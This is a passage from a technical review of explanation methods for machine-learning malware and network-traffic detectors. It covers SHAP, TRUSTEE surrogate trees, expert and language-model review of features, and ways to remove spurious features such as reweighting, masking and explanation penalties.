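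### When an attribution of zero is misleading

SHAP values, like the attributions from integrated gradients, add up to the difference between the model's output for the file and its output for a baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a user of scores with this property cannot, in general, do better than guessing whether a small change in a feature would alter the model's output.

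The simplest case has only one feature, such as the entropy of a file's code section. Suppose the malware score is 0.2 at both the baseline entropy of 0 and the file's entropy of 6.5, but jumps to 0.9 at 6.6. The attribution must equal the difference between the first two scores, which is zero, even though raising the entropy by only 0.1 would change the verdict.

The theorem concerns the worst case among flexible models such as neural networks, and linear models are an exception. It also assumes features with more than a few possible values, so it applies to entropy or file size but not directly to n-grams that are either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues also found the failures in practice, on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They recommend the more direct approach of varying the feature many times and observing the model's output, as in an intervention test.

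### How TRUSTEE builds a surrogate tree

SHAP explains one file at a time, and an analyst has to average the results to describe the whole detector. TRUSTEE, which Mohammed and Zhang applied to malware, instead produces one small decision tree for the whole model. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, designed it for classifiers of network traffic. It needs only the training data and the ability to query the classifier:

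1. Run the classifier on the training data and record its outputs. These replace the true labels, because the tree should imitate the classifier's mistakes too.
2. Draw a random sample, fit a decision tree to one part of it and test the tree on the rest.
3. Find the test examples on which the tree and the classifier disagree. Add them to the data again with the classifier's labels, so that later samples contain more of them. Then return to step 2 for the next tree.
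4. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that imitates the classifier best. Prune it to the k branches that cover the most examples.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, and choose the pruned tree that agrees best with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with samples of 30% of the data, 50 rounds, ten repetitions and k = 10. For one classifier of network attacks, the unpruned tree had 899 nodes, too many to read, so the team pruned it to the top three branches.

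Steps 4 and 5 use two different measures. Fidelity is how well the tree reproduces the classifier's outputs. For labels, it is the F1 score with the classifier's verdicts treated as correct. For numerical outputs, it is R², the share of the variation that the tree reproduces. Stability is the average agreement between trees. For two trees T and T′ and n examples, agreement is

A(T, T′) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[T(xᵢ) = T′(xᵢ)]

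where the bracket counts 1 if both trees give example i the same label and 0 otherwise. When the team ran TRUSTEE 50 times without step 5, mean agreement was usually high but fell to about 80% in a few runs.

Trees with high agreement can still use different features. If certificates and installer messages nearly always occur together, a tree that splits on one will label almost all files the same way as a tree that splits on the other. An analyst who sees only the chosen tree will not know about the alternative.

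### A perfect imitation with the wrong bytes

One of the first models Jacobs and colleagues examined was a neural network that distinguishes VPN traffic from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each recording. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. TRUSTEE produced a decision tree with three tests, each on a single byte, that matched the network's classification of every test sample (a fidelity of 1.00).

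The tree's first test was whether byte 49 is at most 17. Every recording of ordinary traffic includes an Ethernet header, but about 90% of the VPN recordings lack one, so byte 49 holds different information in the two classes. In most VPN recordings it is the protocol number (6 for TCP, 17 for UDP), while in ordinary traffic it is part of a machine's hardware address. The team had used the tree to find an artefact of how the traffic was recorded.

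They then changed the three bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble ordinary traffic. A network that followed the tree's rules would have misclassified all of these recordings, but the actual network's F1 score remained at 0.955. The score fell to 0.856 when they altered bytes 32 to 63, to 0.734 for bytes 0 to 63, and to 0.398 for the first 128 bytes, where average recall was 55.5%, close to guessing. Some of this decline may be due to the unfamiliar input, but the network could evidently recognise the headers from many other bytes. The tree reproduced the network's classifications perfectly without showing which bytes the network needed.

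The team measured fidelity on unaltered recordings, in which the bytes of a header vary together, so the measurement could not reveal the difference. Two of their other experiments also compare a tree with the classifier's response to altered traffic.

| Classifier | Leading features in the tree | Change to the traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN detector | Three header bytes | Replaced those bytes | No change in F1 |
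| Detector of Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server reveal its memory | Size of the server's largest packet | New attacks with similar packet sizes, but the attacker closes the connection sooner | None of 1,000 attacks detected |
| Kitsune, on the Mirai recording | Number of packets in about 1 minute and 1.5 seconds | Spaced out the attack packets | Anomaly scores fell to the range of normal traffic |

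The Heartbleed detector should have recognised the new attacks under the tree's first rule, since their packets were still large. It must also have depended on something else, probably the unusually long connections in the original recording. The experiment supported the tree only for Kitsune. It showed that Kitsune's scores depended heavily on traffic volume, which helps to answer a question that the earlier comparison with a packet-counting rule left open.

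Fidelity also does not measure whether a surrogate has captured what makes the original model accurate. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) used linear surrogates to study neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates imitated a network closely but did not reproduce its advantage over simpler models. In several cases they predicted less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

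Limiting the size of a tree can also leave out rules that the classifier uses. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) proves, for a simple setting, that the operator of a decision system can hide an obviously discriminatory rule from such a tree. A similar omission can occur in malware classification without anyone intending it. TRUSTEE keeps only the branches that cover the most examples, so it can drop a rule that affects few files, such as one for an uncommon packer.

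Agreement between explanation tools does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut. In *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), a study of how to collect better network data, the decision trees TRUSTEE extracted from four different models had identical top nodes. SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, also pointed to the time-to-live field in the packet header. The researchers considered the evidence from SHAP and LIME insufficient to prove a shortcut, so they looked for a cause in the network and found that almost all the machines generating harmless traffic produced the same time-to-live value.

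### Finding a signal that the user does not suspect

In these examples, experts already suspected a shortcut or knew the data well enough to recognise one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't already suspect a particular shortcut. They trained image classifiers to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they added an artefact to one class, either a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

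They counted a model as flawed only if adding the artefact to other images made it predict the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10% of the time. They therefore knew which models relied on the artefact, which is rarely possible with a real malware detector.

For images with the hospital tag, they compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means that the two are identical. The results for integrated gradients were:

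| Task | Flawed model, which relies on the tag | Sound model, which does not |
|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On the dog images, the map highlighted the tag almost as strongly for the model that ignored it as for the model that used it. An analyst who saw only the map would have had little basis for telling the two models apart. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it.

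The team also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model before. Some participants saw attribution maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and some saw the results of TCAV, which measures a model's dependence on a concept the user chooses. A control group saw only the predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

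| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warned of artefacts | Flawed model, warned of artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the flawed model. Explanations lowered its rating from 4 in the control group to a neutral 3 in all three groups that received them. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rated it 2. TCAV requires the user to specify the concept to test, so it helps little if the user has not thought of the artefact.

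Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models for each artefact on images of simple shapes. They then trained another classifier to predict from a single explanation whether the model behind it was flawed, and tested it on explanations from models not used in its training. Depending on the artefact, it was right 72% to 83% of the time with attribution maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

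The original study's figures are consistent with this reply. For images without the tag, the maps from flawed and sound models had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which Adebayo and colleagues regard as weak, for three of the four attribution methods. The maps differed, but a user with only one model cannot compare them. Cardozo and colleagues also trained their classifier on many models with the same artefact and the correct answer for each, and a developer looking for an unknown artefact has no such examples.

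Other studies are more favourable. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that attribution methods gave people meaningful help in two of three tasks, including detecting bias, but did not help them understand a model's failures. It suggests this is because an attribution map shows which regions a model uses but not what it detects in them. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) link a prediction to specific regions of specific training images, and report that this exposes shortcuts that ordinary attribution misses.

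All four studies used images, so their results may not transfer directly to malware. A list of features with "Microsoft Corporation" at the top is easier to interpret than a blurred heat map. But many static features, such as the frequency of a byte value, are as hard to interpret as a blurred background, and an artefact that affects hundreds of them slightly may not produce an obvious entry in the list.

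### What a ranked list can establish

A ranked list can reduce tens of thousands of features to a few dozen candidates that an analyst has time to look up in the files. The list is more useful if the analyst groups correlated features first and repeats the ranking with different samples and tools, since a single run may show only one of several equivalent traces.

A detector may still work without a feature that an explanation ranks highly. Jacobs and colleagues examined a classifier that recognises network attacks using 4,480 features, each based on one bit of a packet header. They repeatedly removed the top-ranked features and retrained the classifier until only bits from one optional part of the TCP header remained. Its F1 score fell only from 0.999 to 0.990. An intervention test can show whether a detector needs a feature, and retraining without the feature can show whether another can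 replace it.

A feature can be harmful even if the explanation tool does not list it. Its weight may be zero only because L1 regularisation selected a nearly identical feature instead, or it may belong to a branch that TRUSTEE pruned. It may also be missing from the files the analyst examined but common in those the detector will process later. Retraining the detector without the listed features can even make it rely on such a feature as a substitute.

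The ranking also does not show whether a feature is spurious. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) concludes that this is hard to decide without knowledge of the field. A signing certificate and a call that encrypts documents can have the same SHAP value, and only someone who knows what they are can tell which one describes the program's behaviour.

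## Expert review of the features a detector relies on

Mohammed and Zhang set out a repeatable procedure for judging which features on a ranked list describe behaviour, and carried it out with help from security experts.

### From a ranked list to a label

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the detector several times on samples that overlap as little as possible. Run the explanation tool each time and keep every feature with an importance above zero.
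2. Choose representative files that contain the feature and find where it occurs in them.
3. Read the surrounding bytes and note the part of the file. The same six bytes could be machine code in one place and text in another.
4. Count the files that contain the feature in four groups: unpacked goodware, packed goodware, unpacked malware and packed malware.
5. Label the feature as behaviour or artefact.
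6. Repeat this for the whole list, then judge whether behaviour or artefacts dominate it.

The fourth step matters because a reviewer cannot tell from counts by class alone whether a feature is a sign of malware or of packing. The reviewer can tell by comparing packed goodware with packed malware. That comparison was impossible for "QQSV" because the mix of samples in which it ranked first had no packed goodware.

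The second step is easy to do badly, because a byte n-gram can come from different places in different files. Suppose 10% of the files with a certain n-gram have it in the code and the rest have it in the certificate. A reviewer who opens five of them at random has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing only certificates. With 30 files, the chance falls to 4%. Mohammed and Zhang do not report how many files they opened for each feature.

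### A certificate fragment, byte by byte

The n-gram 06 03 55 04 0B 13 was the leading feature in one run with 40% packed goodware and in another with 80%. Around such n-grams, Mohammed and Zhang found time stamps, issuer details and the addresses of lists of revoked certificates, all of which belong to the file's signature. The ASN.1 encoding gives the type of each entry, then its length, then its value, so a reviewer can decode the six bytes:

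| Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 06 | An identifier follows |
| 03 | The identifier is three bytes long |
| 55 04 0B | Identifier 2.5.4.11, "organisational unit name" |
| 13 | Text follows, in a format called PrintableString |

The next step is to count the n-gram in each group except unpacked malware, which the collection lacks.

| Mix | Unpacked goodware | Packed goodware | Packed malware |
|---|---|---|---|
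| 40% packed | 1,616 of 2,637 (61%) | 1,228 of 1,758 (70%) | 220 of 4,396 (5%) |
| 80% packed | 549 of 879 (62%) | 2,448 of 3,517 (70%) | 233 of 4,396 (5%) |

The n-gram appears slightly more often in packed goodware than in unpacked goodware, and about 13 or 14 times as often in packed goodware as in packed malware. It therefore indicates that a file is signed rather than that it is unpacked.

The verdict is "artefact", since the program would behave the same without its signature. Even a signed program can lack the n-gram, because some certificates have no organisational unit and others store the unit's name as UTF-8, which changes the n-gram's last byte from 13 to 0C.

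### A criterion for calling a feature spurious

This verdict depends on whether the feature would change if someone rebuilt the same program with another compiler, or obtained it from another source, and its behaviour stayed the same. A feature that would change is spurious for a detector that is supposed to recognise behaviour.

| Feature | Same program, different build or source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
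| "QQSV" in the code | Another compiler may save different registers | Artefact |
| Organisational-unit n-gram | Disappears if nobody signs the new build | Artefact |
| Address of Google Play in an app | May be missing from the version in another market | Artefact |
| Instruction sequence "jmp mov push push" | Unknown until someone rebuilds the program | Undecided |
| Import of a function that encrypts data | Normally stays if the program calls it | Behaviour, with reservations |

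Mohammed and Zhang do not state such a rule, and it would leave undecided many of the instruction sequences that they count as behaviour.

The reservations about the import come from the limits of static evidence. *MARS* (2026), a study of language models as malware analysts, notes that such evidence may reveal a capability without showing whether the program uses it. The import's absence is even less informative, because a packer can hide the import. A detector can use both the presence and the absence of a feature, so a reviewer should judge them separately.

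For a numerical feature, the reviewer has to compare how much it changes when a program is rebuilt with how much it differs between malware and goodware. Another compiler may make a program's code 10% larger, for instance, but that would rarely affect the verdict if code size typically differs between the classes by a factor of three.

### App markets, missing signatures and packing

Three kinds of feature fail the criterion but can still indicate risk. One is the market an app comes from. Suppose 1% of the apps in one market are malicious and 10% in another. The odds of malware are then 1 to 99 in the first and 1 to 9 in the second, which is 11 times higher. A company that screens its employees' phones has good reason to use that information.

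An app does the same things whichever market it comes from. A detector also learns the proportions in its training set, which may be far from the real ones. This is why the detectors Chow and colleagues trained failed once the markets were swapped.

There is a similar argument for signatures. Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, had 110 people classify 20 Windows programs. Apart from antivirus results, the experts among them consulted the signature more often than any other static property of the file. They saw the signer's certificate and whether it was valid. But a missing signature doesn't show what a program does, and it is a poor sign of risk in a company that writes its own unsigned tools.

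Packing is the hardest case because attackers do use it to hide code. One of the features in the 40% mix appears to record whether the section where the program starts is writable, as it often is when a packer restores the code in place. The feature was present in 36% of the packed malware, 8% of the packed goodware and only two of the 2,637 unpacked goodware files. Within this collection, it is a sign of risk. But a different packer could remove it without changing the program inside, and the difference between 36% and 8% depends on which packers each group used.

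Experts can make the same mistake as a detector. One of the 20 programs in the experiment by Aonzo and colleagues was a component of the video game *Fallout 4*, and most of the experts called it malicious. This may be because games often use obfuscation that analysts associate with malware.

All three features are spurious if a detector's score is meant to describe behaviour. They can still be useful as separate inputs to a score that estimates risk, with rates measured where the detector will run. The operator can then update those rates when a market improves its checks or developers adopt a new packer, which is much harder when the information is encoded in the weights of hundreds of n-grams.

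### What analysts look at, and what models use

The study by Aonzo and colleagues also provides evidence about the reviewers themselves. In it, 38 experts and 72 novices had an hour to classify 11 malicious and 9 harmless programs. The report on each program started blank. Participants revealed one kind of evidence at a time, such as network traffic or imports, and each reveal reduced the points they could win, so the researchers could see which evidence people considered worth having.

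They also trained a random forest and a convolutional neural network on 21,944 reports and ranked the evidence by SHAP value. The table shows selected ranks out of 13, without the antivirus results.

| Evidence | Experts | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Processes | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| File system activity | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Signature | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Header metadata | 9 | 3 | 5 |
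| Sections | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Resources (icons, dialogs, embedded data) | 13 | 1 | 1 |

The two scales differ, since one counts how often experts looked at each kind of evidence and the other measures its influence on a model, but the contrast is still large. Experts preferred to see what a program did when it ran, while both models relied most on its resources. A reviewer of a static detector therefore has to judge the kind of evidence that analysts consult least.

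Aonzo and colleagues suggest two reasons for the models' preference. Malware often hides programs or large blocks of data among its resources. Also, 83% of the reports lacked at least one kind of runtime evidence, which makes that evidence harder for a model to use.

Both models may also have learned to recognise where the samples came from. All the training goodware came from one Windows 10 machine with a large set of free packages installed, while the malware came from VirusTotal. The resources also include the version block, which contains the publisher's name in Windows programs. Both models wrongly flagged two of the nine harmless programs in the game, although their AUC in cross-validation was above 0.99. Nine programs are too few to show that the models relied on sample source, and the study did not test for this.

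The study also tested the models on only the seven kinds of evidence most popular with experts, and they still reached AUCs of 0.95 and 0.97 in cross-validation. But when they received only the evidence that the five best experts had chosen for each program, each model classified just 5 of 13 programs correctly, while the experts got all 13 right. This suggests that the models did poorly with missing evidence, which the researchers had replaced with the most common values. It does not show that they were worse than chance, because guessing would get 5 or fewer right 29% of the time.

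Experts also made mistakes. They classified 80% of the programs correctly on average, compared with 69% for novices, and accuracy did not correlate with years of experience. About half of the experts got more answers wrong than they said they were unsure about, so it is worth having a second reviewer check even confident answers.

Most experts misjudged one harmless program, which the researchers had written to open websites with keyboard shortcuts. It intercepted key presses, as some keyloggers do. The experts saw real behaviour but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A feature can therefore pass the criterion and still be weak evidence of malice.

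### Agreement between reviewers and the time they need

All these results concern people judging whole files, and much less is known about how well they judge features. Mohammed and Zhang do not report how many experts took part, whether they worked independently or how often they agreed.

Raw agreement would not be enough, because most features on such a list may be artefacts. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

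κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two reviewers each label 40 of 50 features as artefacts and agree on 42 of the 50, observed agreement is 84%, but chance would produce 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Kappa is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5, which is only moderate agreement.

In *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models* (2026), annotators assigned malware families independently, discussed the files on which they differed and excluded those on which they could not agree. In a feature review, excluding disputed features would remove the ones that most need attention, such as packing and instruction sequences. A third label, "undecided", would keep them in the review.

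The time needed is also uncertain. Experts in the game took an average of 29 minutes for all 20 programs, and about 11 seconds for each new piece of evidence. Reviewing a feature takes longer because the analyst has to open several files and work out what the bytes mean. Reviewing only the top three features from five runs on each of six mixes would still mean 90 entries. At an assumed ten minutes each, that would take 15 hours for one type of model, although repeated features would reduce the total.

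### Whether review improves detection

Practitioners see a use for this kind of review. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 people who design, manage or use security classifiers. Fifteen thought highlighting important features would help, and ten saw explanations as a way to check whether a model was correct. One developer imagined an expert telling a machine-learning engineer, "your network is learning this, but it should not."

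Only three of the 18 participants had previously encountered highlighted features in a security tool, so most of these opinions were about something the participant had not used. Some participants also worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, reports that explanations often do not correspond to the concepts analysts work with, which is another persistent barrier. A list of byte n-grams, for example, does not correspond to those concepts until someone decodes it.

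Experiments on explanations have had mixed results. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) found that the style of an explanation affected analysts' accuracy, workload and trust, but it used simulated tasks and few participants. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) asked people to rate image classifiers with the help of attribution maps. Their ratings of a classifier that relied on the background varied widely, so showing people a shortcut on a map does not ensure that they reject the model.

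No controlled study appears to show that expert review of features improves a malware detector in use. The closest result comes from analysts reviewing files, not features. Aonzo and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Miller and colleagues in which adding human analysts to an automated pipeline raised the detection rate by 12%. A direct test would retrain one detector without the features experts labelled spurious and another without the same number of features chosen at random, then compare them on files from a source that supplied no training data.

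### Language models as reviewers

A language model could review a long list of features much faster than an analyst. *LLM-FS* (Gill, Haneef K and Madhu Kumar, 2026) tested a related idea, using language models to choose the features for a malware detector. The combined EMBER and BODMAS datasets contained 934,000 files and 2,381 features. A language model received a description of each feature and scored its relevance to the task from 0 to 1. The team then trained four classifiers on the 341 highest-scoring features.

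The paper calls the method "zero-shot" and describes it as using only feature names and task descriptions. But the prompts also contained each feature's average in malware and in goodware, and the difference between them. The language model could therefore favour a feature because it separated the classes in this dataset, just as an ordinary statistical method would.

The table compares accuracy for several ways of choosing the 341 features. Extra Trees, an ensemble of randomised decision trees, is used both to choose features and to classify.

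| Features chosen by | Random forest | Neural network | Nearest neighbours | Extra Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra Trees | 95.4% | 96.5% | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 95.1% | 94.4% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 94.9% | 94.1% | 96.3% |
| Random choice | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 91.9% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.2% | 91.9% | 92.5% | 94.5% |

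The features chosen by Extra Trees gave the best result in every column, and those chosen by GPT-4o beat randomly chosen ones by only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Gill and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models match or outperform strong conventional methods. Random features probably did so well because many of the 2,381 features carry overlapping information. Accuracy on this dataset is therefore a poor test of whether a language model can recognise a good feature.

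GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than random choice with all four classifiers. Their results are identical, which is very unlikely for models from two different companies unless both selected the same features. The method gives a feature a neutral score of 0.5 whenever a model's answer is not a valid number. If most answers from both models were invalid, the selection would have depended mainly on how the software ordered ties. Gill and colleagues say this rule had little effect, but they do not give the share of invalid answers for each model. The two models' results may therefore be weak evidence of how well they judge features.

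The larger problem for expert review is that the language models often gave their highest scores to features describing entropy, sections, imports and headers. Gill and colleagues regard this as agreement with expert knowledge, noting, for example, that high entropy in a section may indicate packing. That is plausible, but the same features can lead a detector to treat packing as malware or to recognise the linker. The language models scored each feature's relevance to malware, not whether it would survive a rebuild, so a feature can seem relevant and still fail the criterion.

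LLM-FS did not check for artefacts. It used a random split of the combined dataset, with no test on another source or on later files, so a shortcut would have improved its results. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A language model acting as a reviewer would need the same material as an expert, including the surrounding bytes, the part of the file and the counts for each group. It could probably decode a certificate fragment from these, since the encoding is a public standard. But *MARS* cautions that a language model's claims about a program remain interpretations of the evidence it received. To check the model's labels, a developer would have to compare them with those of independent experts on the same features. Gill and colleagues did not make this comparison.

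## Removing a spurious feature and checking the result

Once reviewers have labelled a feature an artefact, a developer can change the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label, hide the feature from the detector, or change the training method so that the detector relies on it less. Each remedy usually lowers accuracy on the ordinary test, because the artefact predicts the label there. But in the worked example at the start, the artefact's 27.5-point lead over the behaviour disappeared on software from many publishers. Much of the accuracy that a remedy appears to remove therefore existed only within the dataset.

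### Matching the sources of malware and goodware

The most direct change to the data is to collect both classes through the same channels in the same proportions. The best malware evidence for this comes from the market experiment by Chow and colleagues, which drew half of each class from Google Play and half from other markets, in both training and testing. This lowered DREBIN's F1 from 0.899 to 0.659 and HCC's from 0.936 to 0.775, because the higher scores had come largely from recognising an app's market.

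Researchers who give both classes the same mix of markets still have to choose that mix. The next table compares the half-and-half mix with one in which Google Play apps form the majority of both classes.

| Training mix, same in both classes | DREBIN on Google Play | DREBIN on other markets | HCC on Google Play | HCC on other markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Google Play | 0.740 | 0.659 | 0.799 | 0.781 |
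| Mostly Google Play | 0.774 | 0.573 | 0.829 | 0.706 |

The second mix gained about 3 points on Google Play and lost 8 or 9 elsewhere. A developer therefore has to know where the detector will run before choosing the proportions.

Matching also shrinks the dataset, because each source can supply only as many pairs as it has samples in its scarcer class. In Group A's Windows collection, the malware and goodware came from sources that barely overlapped, so its owners could not have matched the classes without collecting new files. Matching is rare even for Android, where the data is easier to get. Chow and colleagues found that 95% of the datasets they surveyed broke at least three of their recommendations, which include matching the markets.

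### Reweighting the files

If an artefact is common in one class and merely rare in the other, a developer can keep every file and change how much each one counts. Training then multiplies each file's loss by

w(y, a) = P(y)P(a) / P(y, a)

Here y is the label, a indicates whether the file has the artefact, and the probabilities are shares of the training set. The numerator is the share of files that would have this combination of y and a if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share that do have it.

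In a training set of 2,000 files with the same percentages as the worked example, 950 would contain the artefact, so P(a) would be 0.475 for files with it and 0.525 for files without it.

| Group | Files | Calculation | Weight | Files × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodware with the artefact | 900 | 0.5 × 0.475 / 0.45 | 0.53 | 475 |
| Goodware without it | 100 | 0.5 × 0.525 / 0.05 | 5.25 | 525 |
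| Malware with the artefact | 50 | 0.5 × 0.475 / 0.025 | 9.5 | 475 |
| Malware without it | 950 | 0.5 × 0.525 / 0.475 | 0.55 | 525 |

After weighting, the artefact appears in 47.5% of the samples in each class. Naive Bayes would give it a weight of ln(0.475/0.475) = 0, so the verdict would depend on the behaviour instead.

Weighting the files this way makes the model noisier. The fifty malicious files with the artefact now carry almost half the malware's total weight, and each counts 17 times as much as a malicious file without it. A common measure of effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 512 for this set, so the 2,000 weighted files carry roughly as much information as 512 equally weighted ones. If most of the fifty belong to one malware family, the detector may learn the peculiarities of that family instead.

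If none of the malware has the artefact, the formula divides by zero. No other positive weights help, because the weighted share of malware among the files with the artefact is 0/(0 + 900w) = 0 for every positive w. The developer could drop the 900 goodware files with the artefact, but that would leave only 100. In the 0% mix of Mohammed and Zhang, all the malware is packed and all the goodware is unpacked, so dropping either the packed or the unpacked files removes a whole class. The only solution is to obtain the missing kind of file, as Aghakhani and colleagues did when they packed harmless programs themselves.

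Reweighting also requires a record of the artefact for every file. Each additional yes-or-no artefact doubles the number of groups, so ten artefacts and two labels give 2,048 groups, many of which will be empty.

### Deleting or masking the feature

The developer can delete the feature from the detector's input. For a network that reads raw bytes, masking the feature has the same effect, for instance by overwriting the padding with one fixed value in every file. Both methods work even when a group is empty, since a value that never varies cannot predict anything. The developer has to retrain the detector afterwards, because it may otherwise fail on masked files simply from never having seen any.

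After a developer removes a spurious feature, the model can often get the same information from correlated features. Suppose the compiler in the worked example leaves a second trace, which occurs in 95% of the files with the first trace and 2% of the others. The second trace is then in 85.7% of the goodware and 6.7% of the malware. After the developer deletes the first trace, a rule based on the second is still 89.5% accurate on the ordinary test, only 3 points lower than before. On the software from many publishers, it is 61.6% accurate, slightly worse than the original rule, so deleting the first trace has not fixed the detector.

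The developer has to delete related traces together. For a signing certificate, these are every n-gram from the certificate, the features that describe the signer, and the header entry that records the certificate's position and size. The safest way is to strip the certificate from each file before extracting features. Even then, something outside the certificate, such as the publisher's name in the version block, may reveal that the publisher signs its software.

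*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) uses random masking to make a LightGBM detector with 2,381 features harder to evade. During training, the method creates altered copies of each file by blanking out whole groups of features and adding random noise to some of the others. The aim is to make the model depend on "stable and redundant feature patterns" instead of a few fragile ones.

Randomly masking feature groups could make a detector rely more on the compiler, because masking favours any signal that appears in several groups, whether it comes from behaviour or an artefact. A compiler can leave traces in the header, the strings and the code, so a detector can still recognise it when one of these groups is masked, whereas masking the imports hides any behaviour that shows only there. To remove an artefact, a developer has to mask every group that reveals it, in every file.

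### Penalising explanations that an expert marks as wrong

Deletion assumes that a feature is useless in every file. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, keep the feature but penalise the model for using it where an expert has marked it as irrelevant. They prefer this partly because an expert's marks may be imprecise, and partly because a feature can matter in some examples and not in others. Training minimises

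L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n indexes the examples, k the classes and d the features. The label yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability. The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, and the last is the usual penalty on the model's parameters θᵢ. In the new middle term, A_nd is 1 if the expert marked feature d as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. This term grows when a small change in a marked feature would change the predicted probabilities.

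For a linear detector with two classes, the gradient in the middle term is (1 − 2p)w_d, where p is the predicted probability of malware and w_d is the feature's weight, so the term becomes an extra penalty on w_d². If an expert marks the same n-gram in every file and λ₁ is large, the penalty has nearly the same effect as deleting it. As with deletion, though, the weight can move to an unmarked n-gram from the same certificate.

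Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of a small grey square revealed the digit, while in the test images the shade was random. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate in training but 55% accurate in the test. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the network reached without any squares. In a simpler experiment with coloured images, marking 50 of them (0.2%) was enough to change the rule the network learned, as long as every training batch included marked images.

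Developers normally set the strength of a penalty by accuracy on held-back data, but held-back data from the same collection contains the same artefact, so this method tends to select a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. An error of a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger value reduced the network's accuracy to that of guessing.

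They also tried the method without an expert. After training one network, they marked the features with the largest gradients, trained another network that had to avoid them, and repeated the process. On the digits, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but by the last repetition some predictions depended on the squares again. Someone who knows the data still has to choose among the resulting models.

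This evidence comes from images, text and a small table of measurements, not from malware. Two obstacles would arise with static detectors. Tree ensembles such as LightGBM have no gradients to penalise. An n-gram feature is either 0 or 1, and a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it may not accurately predict the effect of removing an n-gram.

### Turning an expert's corrections into training examples

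Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, avoid gradients by turning the corrections into new training data. Their method, CAIPI, works with any classifier and repeats four steps:

1. Choose an informative example, and show the expert the model's prediction with an explanation of it.
2. Ask the expert for the right label if the prediction is wrong. If the prediction is right but the explanation relies on irrelevant features, ask the expert to mark them.
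3. For each marked feature, add several copies of the example with the same label but a different value for that feature.
4. Retrain the model, and return to the first step.

Teso and Kersting tested the third step on pictures of clothing with a misleading patch in one corner. An ordinary network was 48% accurate when the patches became random. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised accuracy to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above 85%, slightly better than a gradient penalty. But the corrections came from a program that made no mistakes. In another experiment, corrections clearly changed the rule learned by a classifier with an L1 penalty but had little effect on one with a squared penalty. These experiments, too, used only images and text.

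The idea suits n-gram features because a program can change a 0 to a 1 in a list of features without producing a working file. If a developer adds one copy of each of the 2,000 files above, with the artefact's value reversed, exactly half of each class will have the artefact. This works even if no malware had it originally, so it solves the problem of the empty group.

One option in CAIPI, copying the feature's new value from another training example of the same class, would fail for an artefact that marks a class, because 90% of the goodware copies would have the artefact again. Reversing a single n-gram leaves the other traces of the certificate in place, so the program should change the whole group together. Even then, the copies may have combinations of features that no real file would have.

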